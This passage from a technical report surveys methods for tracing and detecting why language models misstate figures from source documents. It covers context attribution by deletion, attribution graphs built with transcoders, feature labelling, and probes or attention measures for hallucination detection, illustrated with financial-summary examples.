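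None of these experiments required a model to explain a figure or a verb in a summary. Detecting a strong, artificial signal is also much simpler than reporting which of many small contributions made "rose" score higher than "increased".

An analyst can still use an explanation as a hypothesis to test. If a model's explanation for writing "rose" is that revenue was higher in 2025 than in 2024, the analyst can swap the two figures and see whether the model now writes "fell". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models generate such changes, then checked whether the changes altered the models' decisions. Changes from larger models did so more often. One type of prompt produced smaller edits that looked more like human reasoning but were less likely to change the decision.

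## Tracing one output word to its causes

Swapping two figures in a release tests one guess about why a model wrote a word. Other methods do not need a starting guess. In the simplest ones, researchers change the document and measure how the output changes. In others, they measure or change activity inside the model. This can reveal more, but it takes more work and usually requires a copy of the model's parameters.

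### Deleting parts of the document

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, traced statements to a document by deleting sentences from it. They first had a model write a response, such as a summary of a news article. They then deleted a random selection of sentences, about half on average, and calculated how probable the model's original statement was given the rest. After repeating this with different selections, they fitted an equation to the results:

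log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here p is the probability of the statement, b is a constant, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still in the document and 0 if it is not. The weight wᵢ is sentence i's score, and a high score means the statement becomes much less likely without that sentence. To trace one statement in the middle of a summary, the method keeps the words before that statement fixed.

Most statements depended on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This means it can use fewer runs than there are sentences. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the effect.

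The method is used to find text that caused a statement, which may not support it. If a summary wrongly gives Tarnbrook's 2025 operating margin as 13.0%, a search for supporting text will find nothing. But if deleting the 13.0% in the 2024 column makes the model much less likely to write 13, the model probably read the wrong column. An analyst would have to test single cells to see this, because software that splits text into sentences may treat a whole table as one sentence. Replacing the cell's contents with a placeholder would also be safer than removing the cell, since models seem to find columns partly by counting separators.

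A result is harder to interpret when no deletion has much effect. The model may have used stored knowledge, or the document may contain the figure twice. Suppose Tarnbrook's release gives the 12.0% margin in the table and again in a quotation, and the model writes 12 with a probability of 95% if either remains and 5% if neither does. Deleting only one of the two mentions doesn't change the probability, so both would score zero. Deleting many sentences at once can reveal their effect, because random deletions sometimes remove both. The fitted equation then gives each mention a weight of about 2.9, half the full effect of 5.9.

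Random deletions do not solve the problem of stored knowledge. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common ways to judge a set of scores. One checks whether deleting the highest-scoring passages lowers the response's probability, and the other checks whether the scores predict the effects of further deletions. Both depend on the response becoming less likely when passages are deleted. If a model has memorised a famous company's revenue, the figure may stay likely after every mention of it is deleted, even if the model originally copied it from the filing.

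The cost rises quickly with length. Deleting each sentence of a 3,000-sentence filing in turn takes 3,000 runs, each on nearly the whole filing. Later methods try to reduce this:

- Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, used the results so far to choose what to delete next, which cut the number of runs by up to 30%. Their method needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, so it can work on a commercial model whose provider supplies them.
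- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses deletions to learn which attention heads are good guides to a passage's effect. It can then score new cases from their attention weights, without a new round of deletions. Some heads gave high weights to passages that seemed unrelated to the output, so attention weights alone can mislead.
- *TracLLM* (2025) is a method designed for long documents, where older methods were slow, inaccurate or both.
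- *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to guarantee a good estimate of every passage's individual effect, provided that the model's behaviour is sufficiently stable.

*Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) applied ContextCite to long documents for a different purpose, selecting influential sentences to guide a summary. Whichever version an analyst uses, the result is a list of passages. The list can show which cell a figure came from, but not how the model turned that cell into a word.

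### Splitting the difference between two scores

To look inside the model, researchers can start from the scores of two competing tokens. Each attention head and MLP layer adds something to the residual stream, and the model converts the final total into logits. If researchers treat one scaling step as fixed, that conversion is a simple weighted sum. They can therefore divide the difference between two logits among the components that produced it:

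z_A − z_B = Σ_c (contribution of c to z_A − contribution of c to z_B) + unexplained part

Here c stands for a component or a group of components. The unexplained part appears when researchers replace some components with approximations that are easier to read.

Gap reported an operating margin of 4.6%, and Bing wrote 5.9%. Nobody outside the companies that built Bing's model can inspect it, but invented numbers show how the method would work on a model that got the figure right:

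| Source of the contribution | Effect on 4.6 relative to 5.9 |
|---|---|
| Attention heads that copy from the release | +2.0 |
| MLP layers that add back the impairment charges | −0.9 |
| Features for the word "reported" | +0.5 |
| Unexplained | −0.4 |
| Total | +1.2 |

At a temperature of 1, the total of +1.2 makes 4.6 about 3.3 times as likely as 5.9. If the copying heads had contributed only +0.5, the total would have been −0.3 and the wrong figure, 5.9, would have been more likely. An error may therefore occur because support for the right answer is weak, even when support for the wrong one is not unusually strong.

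The comparison has to be made at the token where the two figures first differ. For 4.6 and 5.9 that is the first digit, but for 4.6 and 4.9 it would come after the decimal point. The unexplained −0.4 could be one small effect or the sum of two large ones that nearly cancel, such as +3.0 and −3.4. The table includes only the components that affect the logits directly, so it would omit a head that found the right row early on and passed this information to the copying heads.

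### Changing the activity inside

The split suggests that without the copying heads the total would be −0.8 and the model would be more likely to write 5.9. Researchers can test such a prediction with an intervention, in which they change some internal activity and then run the rest of the model. They can remove, strengthen or reverse the activity, or replace it with activity from another run. For example, they could give the model a copy of Gap's release with the margin changed to 7.6%, record what the copying heads do, and insert that activity into the original run. If the model then writes 7.6%, those heads carried the figure.

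An intervention gives better evidence of cause than a split does, but a model may compensate for the change. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from copying "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of its attention heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, another in a later layer does so instead, though they did not study this in detail. When they kept the attention of the other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. If they are right, a component can matter in normal use even if removing it doesn't change the output.

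Interventions can also have effects that a simple account of the mechanism does not predict. *Circuit Tracing* reports a test on the sum 36 + 59. When the researchers reversed the features for a final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the final 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. *Circuit Tracing* therefore advises against reading too much into the exact numbers.

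Testing every component separately requires at least one forward pass for each. Researchers can instead estimate many effects at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change. This takes less computation, but the response to a tiny change may not predict what happens when researchers remove a component entirely.

### From neurons to features

A layer does many things at once, so measuring its total contribution to an output word explains little. Single neurons, the small units inside an MLP layer, are also hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that is active at "impairment charge" might also be active at mentions of sports injuries and at a line of computer code, so its activity alone would not show which concept affected the output.

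One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if the combinations are arranged like three arrows 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active, its detector gives 1 and the other two detectors give −0.5, so the concepts are easy to tell apart. But at least one neuron has to take part in representing two or more concepts. The arrangement works best when few concepts are active at once.

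A transcoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a substitute for MLP layers that researchers train to produce the same output from a small number of active features. If aᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is what that feature adds to the output, the transcoder's estimate of the true MLP output y is:

ŷ = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Training reduces the gap between ŷ and y but also penalises the transcoder for having many features active, even though more active features would allow a closer match. In the cross-layer version that Anthropic used, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains that people have to follow. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each covered a single layer.

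| Largest transcoder trained for each model | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reproducing MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the researchers replaced all the MLP layers of the smaller model with its transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of tests. The tests were fairly hard, because the researchers had excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence, but the result still means that the model with the transcoder is not a complete copy of the original.

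Researchers disagree about whether transcoders are necessary. In *Circuit Tracing*, transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on every measure. But Arora and colleagues reported in 2026 that explanations made of neurons could be about as compact as ones made of features from sparse autoencoders, a related method. They calculated each neuron's contribution differently and used a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may explain the difference in results. If their result holds more widely, researchers could avoid training a transcoder for every model.

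### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph combines these ideas for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its links show how much each node contributed to the next. The example of Dallas and Austin shows how researchers build one.

They run the model on "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and record which transcoder features are active. They keep the original model's attention patterns, and add error nodes to make up the difference between the transcoder and the real MLP layers. With these corrections, the rebuilt computation gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The strength of a link from node s to node t is:

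Link strength = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of the source and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to the target. The links into "Austin" add up to its logit, apart from any constant term, as the contributions did in the Gap example.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers prune the graph. They convert the links into each node to shares that add up to 1, and then count indirect routes as well as direct ones. If Dallas supplies 60% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 50% of the input to Austin, then the route through Texas gives Dallas an influence of 30%. A direct link of 10% would raise it to 40%. For the whole graph, where A is the table of shares, the calculation is:

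Total influence = A + A² + A³ + …

The researchers keep only the nodes and links with the most influence on the output, which makes the graph easier to read but less accurate. The default setting removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. In a graph for one made-up acronym, a completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. One of the Texas features was mostly active in text about the state's laws and government, but Lindsey and colleagues grouped it with the others because only its connection to Texas mattered here. They ended up with two routes to "say Austin", one from "Dallas" through "Texas" and another from "capital" through "say a capital".

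The researchers chose these groups of features before testing them on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it write words that were not capitals. The researchers got the model to write Sacramento by replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Replacing Texas with a place that was not a US state sometimes required a stronger change.

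Some of these results do not independently confirm the graph, because the researchers hold some layers at their altered values during an intervention, which forces certain direct effects to match it. The changes in the model's final output are more informative because the set-up does not guarantee them. They support the route through Texas but do not rule out other routes.

### How much the graphs explain

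Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They were judging their own method, and most of the prompts were short. The success rate could be lower for wrong figures in financial summaries, because summaries have many of the properties that make tracing difficult.

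One problem is that error nodes contribute to the output, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, error nodes replaced almost every feature on the scrambled words. A transcoder has features only for patterns it has learned, so an unusual table or a rare accounting term might cause the same problem.

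The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show that information moved from one token to another but not why the heads attended to the earlier token. Lindsey and colleagues list copied words among the cases where the method gives no insight, because the graph only links the earlier word to the output. Most figures in a summary are copied from the document. If the model copied a margin of 13.0% from the wrong column, the graph might show only that the model wrote 13 because there was a 13 in the table.

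A transcoder can also match the model's output by a different mechanism. To measure this, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in its rebuilt version. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graphs therefore seem more reliable for showing the main paths of influence than for measuring the exact strength of each connection.

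The choice of method may affect the explanation of how a model adds. Some researchers have found that models represent numbers as a helix, while the graphs show features that work like entries in an addition table. Both descriptions may predict the right sum, but they would explain a wrong one differently. A joint review by researchers at five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, suggests that transcoders can break up geometric patterns like the helix. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes a July 2025 study of how transcoders can become unfaithful to the original mechanism, and another study of a possible replacement for them.

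The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but found no feature that was active for all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and in larger transcoders each covered a narrower range. Graphs for "rose" in two summaries might therefore contain different features, even if the model chose the word for the same reason in both.

The graphs also show only active features, but the model sometimes produces a word because a feature is inactive. For example, in the familiar-name circuit, the model answers when its "can't answer" features are suppressed. The researchers found those features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Someone who did not already suspect which features mattered would have had to search through millions of inactive ones.

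### Explaining where attention goes

The graphs leave attention patterns unexplained, so Kamath and colleagues added their breakdown of match scores into pairs of features. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each link in the graph. An investigator can then trace a link to the heads that carried it, and then to the features that made those heads attend to a particular token.

The researchers applied this method to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph had shown only that the model answered "B" because of the "B" beside 1945. With the new method, they found heads that matched features for a correct answer, and the model's choice changed when they weakened those features on one option and added them to another. However, error nodes prevented them from finding out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

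In an example closer to checking a financial figure, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether 18 + 5 = 23. Some attention heads checked whether 18 and 23 were separated by 5, and others responded to a mismatch. The model did not seem to work out the sum and compare it with 23. The same heads helped it judge whether a banana is yellow. If a model checks a summary this way, it could accept a wrong figure that has the properties it tests for, although the researchers did not study such a case.

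For Tarnbrook's 13.0%, the method could in principle show that a head matched the row label but not the year. It might still miss the cause, because models seem to find columns by position, and many models add position information directly to the match between two tokens, where the method's features do not capture it. The method also does not automatically show why a head did not attend to the correct cell. Because it uses features of the residual stream in place of transcoders, the links through MLP layers are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the exact prompt under study.

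### Describing features in plain language

Even a complete graph would be hard to use if its labels were wrong. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active, and this can mislead them even in arithmetic, where they can check every case. *Circuit Tracing* reports that a feature for adding 6 and 9 was at first mistaken for one for any sum ending in 5. Labels for ideas such as "caution about the outlook" would be much harder to check.

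Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated both the grouping and the labelling. For each neuron, they calculated which input tokens activated it and which output tokens it made more or less likely. They grouped neurons that were similar in both respects. One language model then wrote a description of each group. Another tried to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone, and more accurate predictions gave the description a higher score.

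They tested the system on the state capitals task, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour for eight groups.

| What the description had to predict | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens that activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Effect on output tokens | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The models' descriptions scored as well as people's on inputs and better on outputs. But the system generated several descriptions and kept the highest-scoring one, an advantage that short human labels such as "Texas" did not have. For the inputs to the "say Austin" group, the human label scored 0.67 and the model's description 0.44. Arora and colleagues still had to choose the number of groups themselves. Their system makes graphs much quicker to label, but a description that predicts how a group of neurons behaves on state capitals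 may not fit the same neurons when the model reads a 10-K.

A description can also fit a feature well but give the wrong idea of what it does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a model that had to name the colour of grass. Two features were active on text about green things and seemed to promote the word "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second feature affected colour codes. When the researchers suppressed it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

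The researchers could tell the two apart by looking at the later features each one affected. They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of three to five similar features and asked which feature in each set would change a model's answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
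|---|---|
| Texts in which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the texts that researchers normally use for labels, the model did little better than chance. The later features helped, but the best result was still far from 0, and ten sets are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary, but it suggests that, in a financial summary, a feature labelled "operating margin" might be active without affecting the margin the model writes.

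### One token at a time

Each attribution graph explains one output token. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that when the method worked, a trained person could usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though interventions took more time. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a similar figure of a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. At one to two hours per token, a 400-token summary would take 400 to 800 hours. If a quarter of the graphs were useful, about 100 tokens would have a satisfying explanation.

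If only a few words determine the message of a summary, as the work on forking suggests, an investigator would need to trace only those. For a wrong figure, the investigator already knows which token to start with, so the length of the document is the greater obstacle.

Lindsey and colleagues had not applied their method to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens. Even Tarnbrook's short extract would probably exceed that, and a 50,000-token filing is 500 times as long as a hundred-token prompt. At 235 active features per token, the filing would have almost 12 million active features. A full graph requires tracing back from each feature, and each trace takes more computation as the text gets longer. The filing would therefore need at least 250,000 times as much computation as the hundred-token prompt. *Circuit Tracing* describes a less demanding approach that starts from the output and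 follows only the most influential nodes, but a person still has to read the result.

Researchers also have to train the transcoder once for each model. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that this takes about 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger estimate also assumes more features and more training text. According to the joint review, saving the activity of every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes of storage, although researchers can avoid storing this much at once by processing the text in smaller portions.

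Anthropic (2025) released software for making attribution graphs, along with a website where anyone can create and explore them. The software initially worked with small open models such as Gemma 2 2B, and later with Qwen3 4B. By the time of the joint review, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site, and several groups had reproduced many of the original findings. But the method requires access to the model's parameters, so a bank that uses a commercial model through an online service cannot trace its summaries this way.

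As a practical compromise, an investigator with access to the model could delete passages to find the few that affect a wrong figure, shorten the filing to those passages, and then trace the figure in the shorter version. This would work only if the model still made the same mistake. It might not, since Liu found that the effect of a risk disclosure on a model's judgement depended on how much other text surrounded it.

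How much of the explanation is lost by tracing a short extract instead of the full filing depends on how models process long documents. The review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others lists this as an open question. The extract could preserve most of the explanation if a few tokens would dominate a graph of the full filing, but it would leave out much of what caused the word if the computation is spread across thousands of tokens.

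## What has been found inside models when they misstate a source

An attribution graph takes an hour or two to read and explains a single token, so most research on errors compares hundreds of right and wrong outputs instead. Researchers measure the same internal activity in all of them and look for a difference. They may then train a detector on that difference, or change the activity and count how many errors remain. This can reveal a pattern that many errors share. But two groups can differ on average while most of their members overlap, so even a strong pattern may not explain why one summary gave Tarnbrook's operating margin as 13.0%.

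Many of these studies rate a detector by its ranking score (AUROC), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50%.

### Detection from outputs alone

Internal methods need access to a model's parameters, so they are worth using only if they catch errors that can't be detected from the output. Pawar and colleagues measured how well errors can be detected from the output, using summaries of 171 of their synthetic financial passages. Their 13 methods could use repeated samples and token probabilities, but could not check a summary against its source.

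One of these methods, semantic entropy, has a model summarise the same passage several times (ten in this test) and groups the summaries by meaning. It then applies the entropy formula for tokens to each group's share of the summaries. If seven of ten summaries of Tarnbrook's release reported a fall in profit and three a rise, the entropy would be 0.88 bits. If all ten agreed, it would be zero, even if all ten were wrong. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all the samples fell into one group, so the entropy was zero and gave no sign of the error.

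The grouping was coarse, however. Software turned each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and put summaries in the same group if their lists were similar enough. Two long summaries that differ only in giving a margin of 12.0% or 13.0% would probably pass as the same. A single group therefore does not prove that the model repeated the same wrong figure ten times. A method that kept the degrees of similarity, instead of sorting the summaries into groups, did much better on summaries by GPT-5.4:

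| Method | What it uses | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Groups of summaries with the same meaning | 49% |
| Von Neumann entropy | Degrees of similarity between summaries | 75% |
| TopK | Token probabilities | 56% |
| CoCoA, better version | Probability of one summary and its similarity to the others | 69% |
| Stacked classifier, best version | Similarity and token probabilities, with labelled training examples | 63% |

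The 75% is a generous estimate of what outputs can reveal, because it is the best of 13 results and the same method scored only 47% on summaries by GPT-4.1 mini. But OpenAI's service returned only one candidate per token for GPT-5.4, which limited the methods that use token probabilities.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that, for questions about long financial documents, errors further from the correct answer were often harder to detect than errors closer to it. Document length did not significantly predict which errors the detector missed.

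### Confident errors in financial calculations

The best evidence that internal activity adds information comes from *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), which tested three small open models on questions about real company filings. Wang used about 6,100 questions from the main dataset, FinQA, each with an extract containing text and a table. The model had to find one to three figures and calculate a change, ratio or share. For each question, Wang took one answer from each model, then sampled eight more and called the first answer confident if all eight agreed with it.

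Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wang trained a linear probe to detect them, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. The probe read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged over all the answer's tokens, including its written reasoning. A second probe read the same layer just before the answer began. The last three columns give ranking scores for confident answers only.

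| Model | Confident and wrong, as a share of all answers | Best single output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 61.5% | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 55.0% | 69.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14% | 62.4% | 71.5% | 75.5% |

The probes clearly beat the output signals, which included token probabilities and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. But their scores should be compared with 62.5% rather than 50%, because that is what the same kind of probe scored when Wang trained it on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random parameters. Such a model has learned nothing about finance, so the probe must have used surface features of the text.

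The probe that read the model before the answer had most of the advantage, even though the model had not yet written a figure. Reading the answer as well added at most four points. The earlier probe may have detected that a question was difficult, or of a type the model often gets wrong. That would help decide which answers to check, but it would not show what went wrong in any of them.

Wang also sorted the errors by comparing the model's written reasoning with the official solution. In a selection error, the reasoning lacked at least one figure needed for the calculation, as when the model reads the wrong row or year. In a computation error, the reasoning included all the needed figures but the result was wrong. The probe's advantage was largest for computation errors and for answers with the wrong sign. It was smaller for selection errors, where the probe scored 66% to 76% and a classifier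 combining the output signals scored 57% to 69%. Tarnbrook's 13.0% would be a selection error, though this sorting cannot distinguish a wrong year from a wrong item.

A probe trained on FinQA did 7 to 16 points worse on TAT-QA, a second set of questions about annual reports, than a probe trained on TAT-QA itself. A probe trained on TAT-QA also did worse on FinQA than one trained on FinQA. Probes used on a set they weren't trained on usually did worse than the output signals. A bank would therefore have to train a new probe for each task. Nobody knows how well a probe would work on summaries, because Wang tested only numerical answers.

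The probe is best suited to choosing which answers people should review. If reviewers checked the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious, they would catch 45% of its errors, compared with 37% if they relied on the model's own judgement and 20% if they chose at random. Among the confident answers, 79% of the most suspicious 5% were wrong. That precision depends on errors being common, as they were here. If only 100 of 10,000 figures were wrong, and the probe flagged the same shares of wrong and correct figures as before, it would flag 17 wrong figures and about 135 correct ones.

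### A direction for unsupported statements

In the work closest to summarising, *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used one model to check text written by another. The checking model, which they call the observer, read a news article followed by a summary sentence. A linear probe then classified the sentence as supported or unsupported, using the observer's residual stream at the final full stop. OpenAI models wrote both kinds of sentence, under instructions either to stick to the article or to add a made-up detail.

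With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe scored 0.99 on one set of news articles and 0.97 on another, where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms. It scored only 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, for example by having a bald man go for a haircut. With Gemma 2 27B as the observer, it scored 0.84 on the stories.

A probe trained on one set of news articles worked almost as well on the other. A method based on word overlap fell from 0.78 to 0.42 in one such transfer. O'Neill and colleagues did not move a probe from one model to another, since each observer had its own. They call the method "generator-agnostic" because the observer does not need to know which model wrote the text. They accept that sentences written to order may have telltale patterns that natural errors lack, so the news scores could be too high.

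A probe on an observer cannot explain the writer's mistake in any case. If Gemma reads a summary by GPT-4.1 mini and its internal state registers a mismatch with the article, that state played no part in producing the summary. To test for a causal role, O'Neill and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B write summaries itself and added the probe's direction to its residual stream at the start of each one. They generated 128 summaries at each strength and had GPT-4.1 judge them:

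| Change to the model | Summaries with unsupported statements | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards "unsupported" | 86% | Under 5% |
| Strong push towards "supported" | 35% | 84% |

The direction affects the output, but it may do so by controlling repetition. A summary that repeats itself has less room to invent anything. Li and Liu had the same problem with one of their fine-tuned models. O'Neill and colleagues also ran a probe on a million passages of ordinary text, and the passages that scored as least like hallucinations consistently contained repeated phrases or formulaic language.

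The direction may therefore partly separate new material from material that has already appeared. This would often have been enough in the news tests, because made-up details are new and faithful sentences mostly repeat the article. It would not help with Tarnbrook's 13.0%, which appears in the release. The probe's results on contradictory stories suggest that it detects more than novelty, but they were also its weakest.

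O'Neill and colleagues looked for the source of the signal in Gemma 2 9B and found a consistent pattern in three MLP layers but none in the attention heads. For a probe on layer 10, layers 7 and 8 raised the score and layer 9 lowered it in all three datasets. They call this late-layer activity, although these layers are early in a 42-layer model. Sun and colleagues linked unfaithful responses in Llama 2 7B to its later MLP layers. They studied the model while it was writing, whereas Gemma was reading errors as an observer, so the two patterns need not match.

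### When attention leaves the source

If a model ignores its source, its attention should show this. Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, first tested the idea on 3,414 translations from German to English, 324 of which contained hallucinations. For each English token, they measured how far the model's attention to the German text was from an even spread:

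W = Σⱼ |F(j) − j/S|

Here S is the number of source tokens and F(j) is the share of attention on the first j of those tokens. With four source tokens and all the attention on the first, W is 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.5. If the attention is spread evenly, W is zero.

In correct translations, attention moved around the source during roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled, whereas in hallucinated ones it was concentrated on a few tokens from the start and moved less. A related measure, how often the model returns to the same source token, had a ranking score of 95.7% for translations that had nothing to do with the source. The score was 67.2% for translations that were only partly detached from the source and close to chance for those that got stuck repeating themselves.

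Onyshchuk and colleagues then applied the concentration measure to 1,116 news summaries, using the attention of T5-base, a small older model. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful summaries a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. The attention signal scored 57.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a source. The 57.4% is inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same summaries they tested it on. A classifier trained on attention measures from one set of summaries scored 44.2% on the other set, worse than guessing.

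The researchers explain that a model can attend to the right part of the source and still misrepresent it. For example, it could attend to Tarnbrook's $179.0 million and then leave out the word "adjusted". The measure would also miss a model that reads the wrong column, because attention can be just as concentrated on the cell containing 13.0% as on the one containing 12.0%. This explanation of the weak result is plausible, but the researchers did not check where attention went in the unfaithful summaries. The paper is also inconsistent about which level of concentration is a warning sign. In describing their method, the researchers treat low concentration as suspicious, but the hallucinated translations had high concentration.

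### The shape of wrong answers

Attribution graphs can show more than attention, because they also include the work of the MLP layers. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, built them for a large number of right and wrong answers and compared their shapes. Llama 3 8B answered questions from three datasets using passages that a search had retrieved, and had to combine facts from several passages. For each dataset, the researchers took 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They merged the features at each token, so every node in a graph stood for a token, and used six measures:

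| Measure | What it records | In correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | Links in the longest chain | Higher |
| Average degree | Links per node | Higher |
| Density | Share of all possible links that are present | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node groups with no links | Lower |
| Branch triads | Share of three-node groups in which two nodes feed the third | Higher |
| Highest PageRank | How much the flow depends on a single node | Lower |

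Wrong answers had shallower and more fragmented graphs, with more of the flow passing through a few nodes. Correct answers involved more activity in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), while wrong answers relied more on early layers. Qwen3 8B showed the same general pattern.

To explain the pattern, Guo and colleagues studied 667 questions whose passages included both useful and distracting material. More of the influence in the model's graph ran between the words of the question when it was right, and more ran directly from the question to words in the answer that came from the passages when it was wrong. They conclude that in the wrong answers the model had matched the question to the text superficially. A similar mistake with Tarnbrook would be to give 12.0% as the adjusted operating margin, because the row for operating margin contains most of the same words.

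The correct and incorrect answers came from different questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the errors. Longer texts also allow longer paths, and the researchers did not report matching the two groups for length. A shallow graph also does not show which mistake the model made, because it would look the same whether the model had taken the wrong year or the wrong company.

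Guo and colleagues trained a detector on the graphs, using 500 per dataset for training and validation and another 500 for testing. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than that of the model judging its own answers, though they do not say whether this means percentage points. They did not compare the detector with a linear probe, which would take far less computation because it does not need a graph for every answer. Asking a model to judge itself is also a weak baseline, as it did worse than a probe for all three models in Wang's tests on FinQA.

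The researchers then tried to correct the errors by changing the model's attention. In the early layers, they increased attention between the question's words by 50% and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they increased attention between the question and the answer by 50%. With all three changes applied together, accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers.

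This is better evidence than a comparison of averages because the researchers' changes made a difference. But they tested the changes on the same 667 questions they had used to decide what to change, and did not report the effect of each change separately. They also measured whether answers were right, not whether the passages supported them. In one example, the model first replied that the text did not give the date of an Allied landing. After the change, it correctly answered November 8, 1942. It may have found the date in the passages or recalled it, since the date is well known. In a financial summary, paying less attention to the document could make the model rely more on last year's figures.

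### Sparse features or simple probes

A detector based on features could in principle also name what went wrong. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for such features in Gemma 2 9B, using sparse autoencoders released by Google DeepMind. A sparse autoencoder is similar to a transcoder, but it rewrites the model's internal state at one point as a small number of active features, instead of replacing an MLP layer. The researchers scored each feature by how much it favoured the wrong token over the right one:

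Cᵢ = sᵢ × dᵢ · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here sᵢ is the feature's activity, dᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream, and u_wrong and u_right convert the stream into the two tokens' logits. Suppose each unit of a feature's activity adds 0.4 to the logit of 13 and subtracts 0.1 from the logit of 12. If its activity is 3, its score is 3 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.5.

To decide which layers to search, Chen and colleagues measured how far the model's feature activations were from their average in correct answers. The gap between wrong and correct answers grew about 20-fold from layer 23 to layer 35. They compare this growth to a phase transition, like water freezing, but that may be too dramatic because they used squared distances. If all the features became twice as active in later layers, the gap would grow fourfold without any change in how the model processed the facts.

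They trained a simple classifier on questions with very short answers, using the 100 highest-scoring features from these layers. They then tested it on similar questions from HaluEval and on TriviaQA, which was not in its training data. The table gives ranking scores.

| Detector | What it reads | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 100 sparse features | 92.9% | 80.4% |
| HaloScope | Full internal states from six layers | 84.4% | 78.9% |
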